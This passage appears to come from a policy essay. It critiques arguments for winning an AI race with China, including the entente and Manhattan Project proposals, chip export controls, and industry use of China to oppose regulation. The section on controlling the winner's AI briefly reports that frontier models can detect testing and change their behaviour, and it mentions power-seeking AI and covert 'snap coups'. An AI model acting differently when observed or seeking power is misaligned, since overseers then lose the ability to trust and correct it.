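Seven weeks later Sam Altman made a shorter and vaguer appeal in the Washington Post, *Who will control the future of AI* (Altman, 2024). He writes that "there is no third option" besides an AI that America and its allies develop and share with the world, and an authoritarian AI whose owners use it to cement their power. He fears that if authoritarian governments lead in AI, they will keep the medical and educational benefits to themselves, spy on their citizens, build cyberweapons and force foreign companies to hand over user data.

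Altman asked for better security at AI companies, public help with data centers and power plants, a clear policy on AI exports and investment, and new international bodies to set norms for AI. He said the international bodies would require a continuing dialogue with China. Companies like his would have received the help with infrastructure. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found the requests detailed but the argument not very new, and detected an undertone that Washington should let the industry regulate itself. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

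There is a third option, in which several countries have powerful AI and none of them sets the terms. Aschenbrenner tries to rule it out by arguing that a small lead becomes total dominance. Altman needs to rule it out too, but he makes no such argument. He also never explains how being ahead would let Beijing extract data from American companies. Beijing can already make demands of companies that operate in China, but for the rest it would need some other leverage, such as their dependence on its technology.

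### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, devoted most of *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) to the good that AI could do. He thought "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, could arrive as early as 2026. He expected it to cure diseases and reduce poverty, but saw no strong reason to think it would favor democracy. He wrote that AI would probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, and that both are useful to autocrats.

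He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", a term he took from a forthcoming paper by the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the "stick") and offer more and more countries a share in AI's benefits (the "carrot") in return for supporting its strategy for promoting democracy. This would isolate its worst adversaries, who would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

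The plan appeals to political liberty, Western leadership and prosperity, and to fears of military defeat and automated repression. Its terms for other states are hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched developed countries and did little for poor ones, but he does not say whether a neutral government would be denied benefits such as a new malaria treatment. Withholding the treatment would make sick people suffer for a decision that many of them had no part in, while providing it would leave the coalition with less to bargain with than he suggests.

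Amodei is more cautious than Aschenbrenner about whether a lead would last. He says democracies "may be able to" turn their superiority into a durable advantage, and that even a temporary one would be worth having. In a footnote, he says he expects AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine. He was less guarded in a January 2025 Wall Street Journal article written with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. There Amodei (2025) predicted that AI would likely surpass Nobel Prize winners across most of science by 2027, and asked the incoming administration for strong export controls as part of "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world".

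### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that congressional leaders appoint to advise Congress, published 32 recommendations on November 19, 2024. MeriTalk reported that the first asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission defined as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies.

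Commissioner Michael Kuiken argued in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover, and said the commission had largely left the details to the executive branch. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon. Helberg told Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. That is true, but such a shift is much less than permanent victory and would hardly justify a second Manhattan Project.

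The commission appealed to national leadership more than to liberty, and mostly feared that China would build AGI first. Its evidence for this fear was weak. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's statement that the two countries were "neck and neck", but the commission was describing critical technologies in general and said the leader varied from one to the next. The statement does not show that China had a crash program to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence "threadbare" in his Obsolete Newsletter on the day the report came out.

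The comparison with the Manhattan Project also weakens the case for a permanent lead. The project gave America a monopoly on the most powerful weapon yet built, but the monopoly lasted four years, and Soviet spies inside the project helped end it.

### How a lead could become permanent

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the belief behind these texts the "dominance doctrine" and breaks it into three steps:

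1. AI takes over AI research, and the leader's advantage grows until nobody can catch up.
2. The leader uses its AI to create weapons and defenses that no rival can match.
3. The leader uses its military power, or threatens to, and shuts down every other AI program.

The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control the AI it has built.

If the lead is permanent, that is mainly because of the third step. Suppose AI's capability doubles every six months and a rival is a year behind. The rival will always have a quarter of the leader's capability, but it will reach each of the leader's levels a year later. The leader pulls further ahead only if the doublings come faster and faster. According to the doctrine, they will, but if progress ever runs into a limit, the rival can close the gap. To secure its lead for good, the leader has to stop the rival while it still can. Altman and the commission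 do not mention this, but Aschenbrenner writes that America may have to enforce a ban on other countries' superintelligence.

So far, the argument's claims about timing have held up best. In August 2024 Kannegieter (2024) wrote that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Since then expert estimates have moved closer to Aschenbrenner's, and Rendall and colleagues think that coding agents may already show the early stages of AI speeding up its own development. Predictions of a runaway lead have held up less well. *The three main doctrines* quotes an Anthropic pitch to investors which said that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That could yet come true, but the gap between the best American and Chinese models was still small in March 2026.

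### Copying and slow deployment

An American lead would not last if China could steal the discoveries behind it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks which step in building AGI America could keep China from reproducing. Aschenbrenner says an algorithmic recipe could be passed on in an hour-long phone call, and that anyone who stole a finished model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could start their own intelligence explosion. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the CCP has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs.

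Aschenbrenner's remedy is military-grade secrecy. His argument depends almost entirely on it, because he thinks China can build enough compute. He could say that China can catch up only before the intelligence explosion begins, but security would then have to hold during the months when a rival would try hardest to break it. A defender less sure of China's compute could add that stealing a model doesn't provide the chips to run it, so a thief with fewer chips would run fewer copies and make slower progress. This is probably the best argument for export controls.

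A country also has to produce a new technology and learn to use it before it can win a war with it. Amodei lists limits on even a very intelligent system, including experiments that take a fixed time, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits that people are slow to change. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics make a similar point about military procurement and production. The weapons used to defeat Iraq in 1991 had taken decades to develop, buy and practice with.

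Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories and that superhuman hacking would need none. Hacking is the more convincing example because software can spread in hours. But a country can keep critical systems off networks and use its own AI to find security flaws before an attacker does. An attack might cripple an army for a week without giving the attacker lasting control over the country.

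### Nuclear weapons

China can deter an invasion as long as it is confident that some of its nuclear missiles would survive. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove that confidence. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and thousands of interceptors would be available for each missile that was still launched. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which the defenders stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles, to show what missile defense can already do.

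Even if America could stop 99 percent of China's nuclear warheads, the rest could destroy much of several cities. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 warheads, so at least six would get through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat a scheme to neutralize a nuclear arsenal even if a superintelligence designed it. Rendall and his co-authors are less sure. They compare people guessing at what a superintelligence could do to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Still, an American president would have to risk several cities on a system never tested in a real nuclear war. A lead in AI would have to be overwhelming, and visibly so, before anyone could safely use it to disarm China.

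### Who controls the winner's AI

According to *The three main doctrines*, people who expect dominance and people who expect extinction largely agree about how powerful superintelligence would be, but disagree about whether its makers could control it. If they could not, it might destroy America even if America built it first. This is why the physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, considers Amodei's strategy bad for American national security whatever one thinks of China. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI that seeks power for itself would emerge by 2043.

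Aschenbrenner takes this danger seriously, and his idea of using part of a lead to work on safety is the best reply to Tegmark, but it works only if the leader notices that something is wrong and is willing to stop. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would do either. Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior, and the current Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. A leader who believes that losing means permanent subjugation will also find it very hard to give up months of that lead.

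Another danger is that a few people could use their control of the system to seize power. *The three main doctrines* describes "snap coups" by an official, an executive or an engineer with a hidden way into the system. Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge partly because he fears that a company's chief executive could overthrow it. He trusts the American constitution to restrain the government, citing generals who refuse illegal orders. But he also says that a dictator's robot army would be perfectly obedient, which would end the risk of a coup against the dictator. A robot army would be just as obedient to an American president, so anyone who wants America to win for the sake of liberty has to explain what would replace generals who can refuse illegal orders.

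### If the losing side strikes first

A country that believes the first to build powerful AI wins for good has a reason to attack before a rival builds it. States have started wars before because they feared a rival's growing power, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Suppose China's leaders think there is an even chance that an American lead will end in their subjugation. If they consider subjugation more than twice as bad as a war now, and think a war would prevent it, they have reason to fight. They could hack or bomb American data centers. A crisis over Taiwan, where manufacturers make a large share of the world's advanced chips, would also be more likely to end in war. Aschenbrenner accepts much of this argument. He writes that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous" and explains in a footnote that countries will want to disable enemy data centers before the leader pulls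 away for good.

Chinese leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act, a possibility that Rendall and colleagues also consider. But then those who argue for a race are urging American leaders to take superintelligence seriously while counting on Chinese leaders not to. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and a congressional commission have all published their views, so Chinese leaders can read them.

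America's nuclear weapons are a better reason to expect restraint. China seems unlikely to bomb data centers in a country that could destroy it in return. But if nuclear deterrence is that reliable, China's own missiles should protect it from a more advanced America, and the American advantage is no longer decisive. If superintelligence is going to make those missiles useless, China's last chance to use them comes before that happens. In 1962, Kennedy's government risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, though those missiles threatened America with much less than permanent defeat.

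Defenders of racing can also argue that the alternatives are worse. Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty would not last, because a country could cheat for a few months and gain everything. He says Cold War arms control worked because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building more would gain little. This is a serious objection to a treaty that relies on trust, but it has less force if the treaty includes close monitoring, particularly of large data centers. However, Rendall and colleagues expect that more efficient algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

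Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal to prevent a desperate attack. Once America was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own AI. America would be making this offer when China had the most reason to strike, and would soon be strong enough to break its promise. Amodei's terms would be even harder for the CCP to accept. He wants to give people in autocracies AI that their rulers cannot censor, and imagines every dissident carrying an AI that gives superhuman advice on how to bring down a dictator.

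Aschenbrenner says that America took this path with nuclear weapons. But by the time of the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and the two countries drafted the treaty together. America had made its offer in 1946, when only it had nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan proposed international control of atomic energy, but America would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union refused.

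## 2025: American dominance, and a dispute over what winning means

Aschenbrenner and Amodei had at least explained what they thought America would gain by building powerful AI first. In 2025 the American government made winning the AI race its declared aim, but people who shared that aim disagreed about what would count as winning. Some thought America would win by keeping its best chips away from China. Others thought it would win by selling chips and software to as much of the world as possible, which for some of them included China.

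### Wang's advertisement and DeepSeek's model

Alexandr Wang paid for a full-page advertisement that appeared in the Washington Post on January 21, 2025, the day after Trump returned to office. It was addressed to Trump and read "America must win the AI war". Wang, then 28, was chief executive of Scale AI, which uses hundreds of thousands of contractors to label and produce training data for AI companies. In an interview with Albergotti (2025), *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, he said, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one ..."

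The slogan doesn't include a reason, but Wang cites jobs, growth and national security in the accompanying letter, which Scale AI published. He feared that America would end up "falling and staying behind". He doesn't mention democracy or liberty in the letter, though Transformer counts it among appeals that treat China as a threat to American democracy.

His main request was that the government divide its AI spending more as the big technology companies do. He wrote that the Chinese government spends about ten times as much as the American government on putting AI to use, and that Washington spends badly, with roughly 90 percent of its AI investment going into algorithms. The companies put 60 percent into compute, 30 percent into data and 10 percent into algorithms. This argument is weak, because the government has little need to buy what companies are already buying, and basic research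 is what they have least reason to pay for. The change would also have suited Wang's company, which sells data. His comparison with China leaves out private investment, where America is far ahead. Wang made a better case when he asked agencies to make their own data usable by 2027 and asked the government's standards institute to develop tests for frontier models, since both would be worth doing even without competition from China.

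DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on Inauguration Day. A week later, American stocks lost more than $1 trillion, as Meyer (2025) reported, and Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries", which he said should be "laser-focused on competing to win". He didn't say what winning was for. But according to Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*, he also thought it was good that somebody was finding faster and cheaper methods. People who make race appeals rarely admit this, even though Americans can use a cheaper method whoever invents it.

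Others drew opposite lessons from R1. David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's AI czar, said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies". Amodei said it made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Sacks's inference is weaker. Six months later he signed a White House plan whose only complaint about Biden's order was that it had "foreshadowed" an onerous regime, and rules that had not yet been imposed cannot explain why a competitor caught up.

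Amodei thought people were overreacting. He told Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, and that R1 fit that trend. The new development was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier. NBC DFW noted that he did not regard the people at DeepSeek as adversaries.

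### Vance and OpenAI on freedom

Vice President Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told foreign leaders on February 11 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Much of what he promised was prosperity: higher wages, new factories and better medicine. But he also gave liberty, by which he mostly meant free speech, as a reason to prefer American AI. He said American AI would be free of ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' right to speak. He complained about European rules on misinformation and about American image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He also accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. TAG24's *JD Vance takes aim at European regulation and Beijing* pointed out that he never named China.

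Vance warned that buying cheap technology from such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Economic dependence is a reasonable fear for a small country. But a few minutes earlier he had said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. A minister listening in Paris could conclude that depending on either supplier would limit what her parliament could decide. Vance needed to explain why American pressure would be milder or easier to resist. He could have pointed to American courts, a free press and elections, but he relied on the word "authoritarian" to make the contrast.

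OpenAI (2025) made liberty central to the proposals it sent the White House on March 13. It wanted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". It also spelled out the principles, which few speakers do:

- a free market with fair competition;
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, if they follow common-sense safety standards;
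- no government use of AI to amass power, control citizens or coerce other states.

The ban on using AI to amass power is a principle of political liberty, and it would bind the American government as much as the Chinese government. But the list includes nothing about elections, courts or legislatures. By this definition, AI can be democratic even if voters have no say over it. In the same document, OpenAI asked for relief from AI laws that elected state legislatures might pass.

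OpenAI's export proposals show how the principles would work abroad. OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of countries in Biden's rule on chip exports but drop the caps on how much compute a country could buy. Tier I would contain American allies, along with other countries that commit to democratic AI and are unlikely to let chips leak. Tier II would contain countries with a record of letting chips leak, and Tier III would contain China and the few countries aligned with it. An undemocratic ally would therefore get into Tier I, so the proposal would reward alignment with America and care with chips more reliably than it would reward freedom. OpenAI borrowed terms from sales planning, calling the whole world except China and its friends the "total addressable market" and the countries that would rather build on "democratic rails" the "serviceable" part of it.

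OpenAI conceded that R1 was at best on par with several American models, but reasonably cited it as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

### The Senate hearing

Two months later, Altman and three other executives appeared at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, said in his opening statement that whoever leads in AI "will shape the 21st century global order", and that America had to beat China for its economic and national security. He also spoke of entrepreneurs' freedom, which he contrasted with European regulation, not Chinese repression. Afterwards he told Fox Business that a Chinese win would be "catastrophic" (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

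Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to win. She wanted to do it with federal research money, electricity, hundreds of thousands of new electricians, and the subsidies for chip factories that Congress had passed in 2022. She described the contest as one between American openness and a Chinese "closed system". If she meant AI models, she had it nearly backwards. Anyone could download the Chinese model R1, while Altman was telling the same committee that OpenAI wanted to release "very capable models" openly at some point. Her description makes more sense for political systems, or for the technical standards that let one company's chips work with another's software. She also said that a president shouldn't use export controls as a bargaining chip in trade talks. That is a good principle whichever side of the chip dispute one takes, because a better trade deal wouldn't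 reduce whatever danger the chips pose in Chinese hands.

Altman made two appeals that day. In his written statement he repeated the free-society justification in nearly the same words OpenAI had used in March, and said he was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's time in office. He offered other governments help with data centers if they would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion construction project, and called the result "a global, growing network effect for democratic AI". When he spoke, he departed from his script and told the senators about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis. America was "just an incredible and special thing", he said, and he hoped some child there was now up late with ChatGPT. This second appeal was to national greatness, which gives only Americans a reason to want the next invention to happen in the United States.

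### The Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, signed by Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. It opens by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, because whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. According to the plan, winning will bring "a new golden age", with an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once.

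Liberty appears only after the opening reasons, mainly as free speech at home. The government was to buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and to test Chinese models for censorship and CCP talking points. The obvious difficulty is that an official has to decide what is objective. On the same page, the White House ordered references to misinformation, diversity and climate change removed from the government's guide to managing AI risks.

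The White House also invited "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" to buy American hardware, models and software. The plan's conditions are about security, whereas OpenAI had asked its non-allied customers to commit to democratic principles. Selling to countries whether or not they are democracies makes sense if the aim is to have the largest ecosystem, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim to be defending free societies.

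The word "dominance" also drew attention in China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it matches the effect Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted in 2018.

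In *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio described success as a world that "continues to run on American technology". The plan also treated "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced compute as a matter of national security, and directed officials to explore ways of verifying where chips are and to draft new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. The government had thus adopted two ideas of winning, spreading American technology and keeping it from adversaries, which conflict when the customer is China but not when it is Japan or Brazil.

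### The case for denying China chips

Amodei had argued for denying China chips since the start of the year. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), he and Matt Pottinger described AI that could soon do work that takes people months or years, "such as designing new weapons or curing diseases". After DeepSeek released R1, he argued in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that the outcome depended on whether China could get millions of chips. If it could, there would be two AI powers. In a passage quoted in *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he argued that even equality would be dangerous, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base to build what its AI designs. If China could not get the chips, America and its allies would lead for a while, and they might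 make that lead last, because AI helps to build better AI.

404 Media replied that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices. That is right, but it doesn't refute the argument about chips, because someone who wants neither country to dominate may still prefer that China's army have less compute.

Amodei told Schneider that controls could work even though DeepSeek had managed to get chips, probably about 50,000 according to outside estimates. Some were smuggled or bought through intermediaries. Others were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits by slowing the links between chips, a restriction engineers soon learned to work around. Nobody should expect controls to stop purchases on that scale, he said, but a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, perhaps close to $100 billion, and a trade that large is much harder to hide.

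He also thought denying China chips would help with safety. A country that stays ahead by holding its rival back has more time to be careful than one that stays ahead by going faster. Like Aschenbrenner, he wanted America to spend part of its lead on making its own systems safe. He admitted that this might be futile, and export rules don't require the leading country to use the time that way. The administration that controlled chip exports in 2025 had sent Vance to Paris to say that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the future.

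On December 2, 2025, Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and was now Anthropic's head of national security, gave the Senate the fullest statement of the case. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said China lacked chips but granted it most of the other advantages. China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as America. Its manufacturing base was more than twice as large as America's, its shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times as large, and it trained far more scientists and engineers. But the best American chip designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers produced perhaps 100 times as many of them. Together, those estimates imply that the American-designed chips had something like 400 times the total computing power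 of the Chinese ones.

Chhabra said the stakes for democratic values were perhaps the most important of all. He cited mass surveillance in Xinjiang and the export of surveillance technology, and said an American victory would give democracies "the opportunity" to build transparency, individual rights and due process into the world's AI. "Opportunity" is the right word, because chip controls can deny the CCP a tool, but democracies would still have to build those protections themselves.

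Chhabra's most vivid evidence of danger supports a different policy, restricting access to American models. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers whom it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The hackers needed only access to an American service, not a Chinese model or smuggled chips. Chhabra did ask Congress to consider barring companies headquartered in China from using frontier American models, as Anthropic already did with its own. But such a ban would be harder to enforce against state hackers using false identities than against registered companies.

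### The case for selling them

To David Sacks, victory meant instead that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", as quoted in Transformer. On this view the competitor to beat is Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the main alternative to Nvidia's chips. A customer who can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which then has more revenue to spend on research and more programmers used to its tools. So Sacks argued that it is better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own.

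Jensen Huang's Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Lisa Su, who runs its American competitor AMD, had made the point more carefully at the Senate hearing, saying that foreign partners who could not get American technology would adopt alternatives that "may be less advanced today but will mature over time". Nearly everyone agrees with her about partners. Even Chhabra praised the administration for wanting to spread the American stack, but he objected to running China's stack on American chips.

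The two positions rest on different expectations about when AGI will arrive. According to Transformer, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, thought that talk of AGI arriving soon did harm and that events had "effectively proven" it wrong. If he is right, the two countries will be competing for decades, and giving up a large market now only to face a stronger Huawei later could be a mistake. Amodei told Schneider that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he called that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to be 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest.

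Suppose controls keep China far behind in compute until 2030 but spur it to build a first-rate chip industry by 2035 instead of 2040. That would be an excellent result for someone who expects AGI by 2030, but to someone who expects none before 2050, it would mostly mean facing a strong competitor five years sooner. Expert forecasts have moved toward earlier dates since Krishnan spoke, which helps Amodei's case. Those who want to deny China chips can also argue that chips help an army and a surveillance state long before AGI. Belief in AGI does not by itself settle the matter, since Altman expected it within four years and still wanted to sell to as many countries as he could, though not to China.

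Chhabra replied that the CCP would not allow China to become "addicted" to American chips. Its policy of "dual circulation" aims to make China independent of foreign inputs while making other countries dependent on Chinese products. He expected Beijing to use American chips until its own were good enough, and then to undersell everyone, as he thought it had with 5G equipment. His argument is the stronger one, because by his account China had been investing in its own chips for more than a decade, so the effort began well before the controls of 2022 and would not end with them. Sacks can answer that companies don't always want what their government wants, and that a Chinese AI developer free to buy Nvidia's chips will do so. That would slow Huawei down, but only for as long as Beijing allowed it.

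The leverage that selling chips to China is supposed to give America would also be hard to use. It depends on the threat to stop selling, but the reason for selling is that cutting China off would drive it to Huawei. If that is so, carrying out the threat would bring about what America was trying to prevent. The threat might still have some force in a crisis, because replacing a whole country's chips takes years, but it would weaken each year as Huawei improved.

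Selling chips to China is also hard to justify on grounds of liberty. A Chinese censor can run his software on an Nvidia chip as easily as on a Huawei one. The policy protects American revenue and perhaps American influence, and its advocates would do better to say so. Denying China American technology also limits the liberty of people there who had no part in their government's policies. Chhabra acknowledged this when he called Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers another "victim" of the CCP's system, but Anthropic's own rule kept Claude from them.

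Both sides have a financial stake in the dispute. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, while Anthropic needs chips itself and competes with the Chinese developers who would buy them. But Anthropic also gave up paying customers when it barred Chinese-owned companies, as Chhabra reminded the senators.

### What the administration allowed

By May 2025 Trump had confirmed that he would rescind Biden's rule on chip exports to the rest of the world, which Cruz said would have "handed over key markets to China". This was a win for the sellers, though many supporters of denial could accept it. By early December the administration had ruled out selling China Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell class. Chhabra praised that decision and urged the administration to refuse to sell the H200 as well, since its performance was close to Blackwell's. He said relaxing the controls could come to look as foolish as letting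 China into the World Trade Organization. Later that month Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

Selling China the second-best chip is an awkward compromise. To hold Huawei back, the chip must be clearly better than anything Huawei makes, or Chinese companies will have no reason to prefer it. But a chip that much better is also useful for training frontier models. Even a chip only slightly better than Huawei's best would have added to China's total compute if Nvidia sold enough of them. By Chhabra's figures, China's shortage is much more one of quantity than of quality, so a rule based only on each chip's performance will miss most of what the denial side is worried about. A limit on the total compute sold would address more of that concern.

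### Karp and the power to set the rules

According to Transformer, Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, has said that "We own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI", and concluded that "We have to dominate and set the rule of law." Palantir supplies AI to armed forces and has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, so it would benefit from a push for American dominance in AI.

This civilizational appeal defends the power of one group of nations to shape the world, whereas an appeal to human rights defends claims that every person has against every government. Chhabra appealed to human rights in his testimony. He called the rivalry "a contest between systems of government, not peoples", and the rights he listed belong to Chinese citizens as much as to Americans. If China became a democracy, most of his objection to its leading in AI would disappear, but Karp's would disappear only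 if China also stopped being an adversary. If an American government used AI to spy on its critics, anyone who had argued from human rights would have to condemn it. Karp's appeal would not require this, because "we" would still own the AI.

Karp mentions the rule of law, and his framing has some merit. Rights need someone strong enough to enforce them, and a free country that loses a war can't protect anyone's rights. But this only justifies being strong enough not to lose, which takes much less than domination. The rule of law also means that the law binds those who make it. If one side dominates and sets the rules, no one outside it can make it follow them.

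Karp's version is also the least useful to Rubio and Sacks, who wanted the whole world to buy American AI. A Kenyan official who cares about human rights has a reason to prefer American AI as long as America respects those rights, but Karp's version offers her only a choice of which country controls the AI.

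## 2018 to 2025: beating China as a reason not to regulate

Technology companies cited China in arguments over domestic laws as well as chip exports. Mark Zuckerberg did so in his 2018 Senate testimony about privacy. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, answered talk of breaking up big technology companies by saying that the Chinese ones were "not going to be broken up". The AI Now Institute, a research group that favors stricter regulation, reports that in 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper calling a set of House antitrust bills a threat to national security. The institute also describes a similar letter signed by twelve former security officials. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations linked to or funded by the big technology companies.

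By mid-2022 Chinese regulators had fined both Alibaba and Tencent, which undercut Sandberg's comparison. The Biden administration also rejected the reasoning behind it, saying in a 2021 executive order that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not tolerance of monopolies at home.

### The American Edge Project

Facebook had meanwhile helped fund a group that made the argument full time. The American Edge Project began in late 2019, and its first advertisement, in August 2020, praised technology for keeping people connected and mentioned no policy, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reports that Facebook's parent company, Meta, gave the group $38 million in its 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. Donors whom the group does not have to name gave another $47.5 million the following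 year.

Between February and June 2024 American Edge spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads about AI, which at least 6 million people saw. The ads warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake America, and one called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". A much more expensive television and online ad followed in May 2025. It said that China's vision "is driven by censorship, oppression, and control" and that America had to protect its "competitive edge" (Axios, 2025).

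The 2024 ads asked people to write to Congress against "anti-innovation legislation" without specifying which legislation, so readers couldn't find out what the rules would cost or whether they would help China. The form letter correctly said that China was ahead in AI patent filings, but that doesn't show that regulation was the cause. When Transformer asked the group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, about the ads, he spoke of a $1.4 trillion Chinese plan to supplant America. He also said that it "matters greatly which country builds the future", but most people who want AI regulation could agree with that.

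### California's SB 1047

Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take steps against catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, and could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of it. The firm argued on a website it set up, stopsb1047.com, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spent on the whole campaign. LAist found that Google, which also opposed the bill, reported lobbying on more than 30 bills in the summer of 2024 without saying how much it had spent on each.

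In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, which made this the worst time for "unproven and arbitrary burdens". It also warned that developers might leave California for other states or countries, including China. But the companies it cited as examples, Apple, HP and Tesla, had moved or expanded to places like Texas and North Carolina. If AI developers did the same, California would lose jobs without any benefit to China.

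OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the narrower question of who should regulate. Its letter said that national security was a federal matter, that states would compete with Washington for scarce experts, and that a clear federal framework would help America keep its advantage over China. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). If we accept OpenAI's argument, it was a reason for Congress to act quickly, which Congress did not do.

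Some opponents had objections that did not depend on China. According to Fortune (2024), the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the bill too vague and feared that developers would be liable for what their customers did with a model. Opponents also misdescribed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for certain dangerous purposes. The text asked only for "reasonable assurance" and said this did not mean certainty, as Lovely points out in *Lies and deception*. The misdescription matters to the argument about China because a rule that demands the impossible would slow American developers far more than one that demands reasonable care.

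According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the legislature's two chambers passed an amended bill by 48 votes to 16 and 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His veto message (Newsom 2024) never mentions China and gives no sign that the warning about China persuaded him. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider where a model was being used. He also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating national security risks. Lovely notes that Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, so the firm may have influenced him in ways the message doesn't show.

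### The attempt to stop state AI laws

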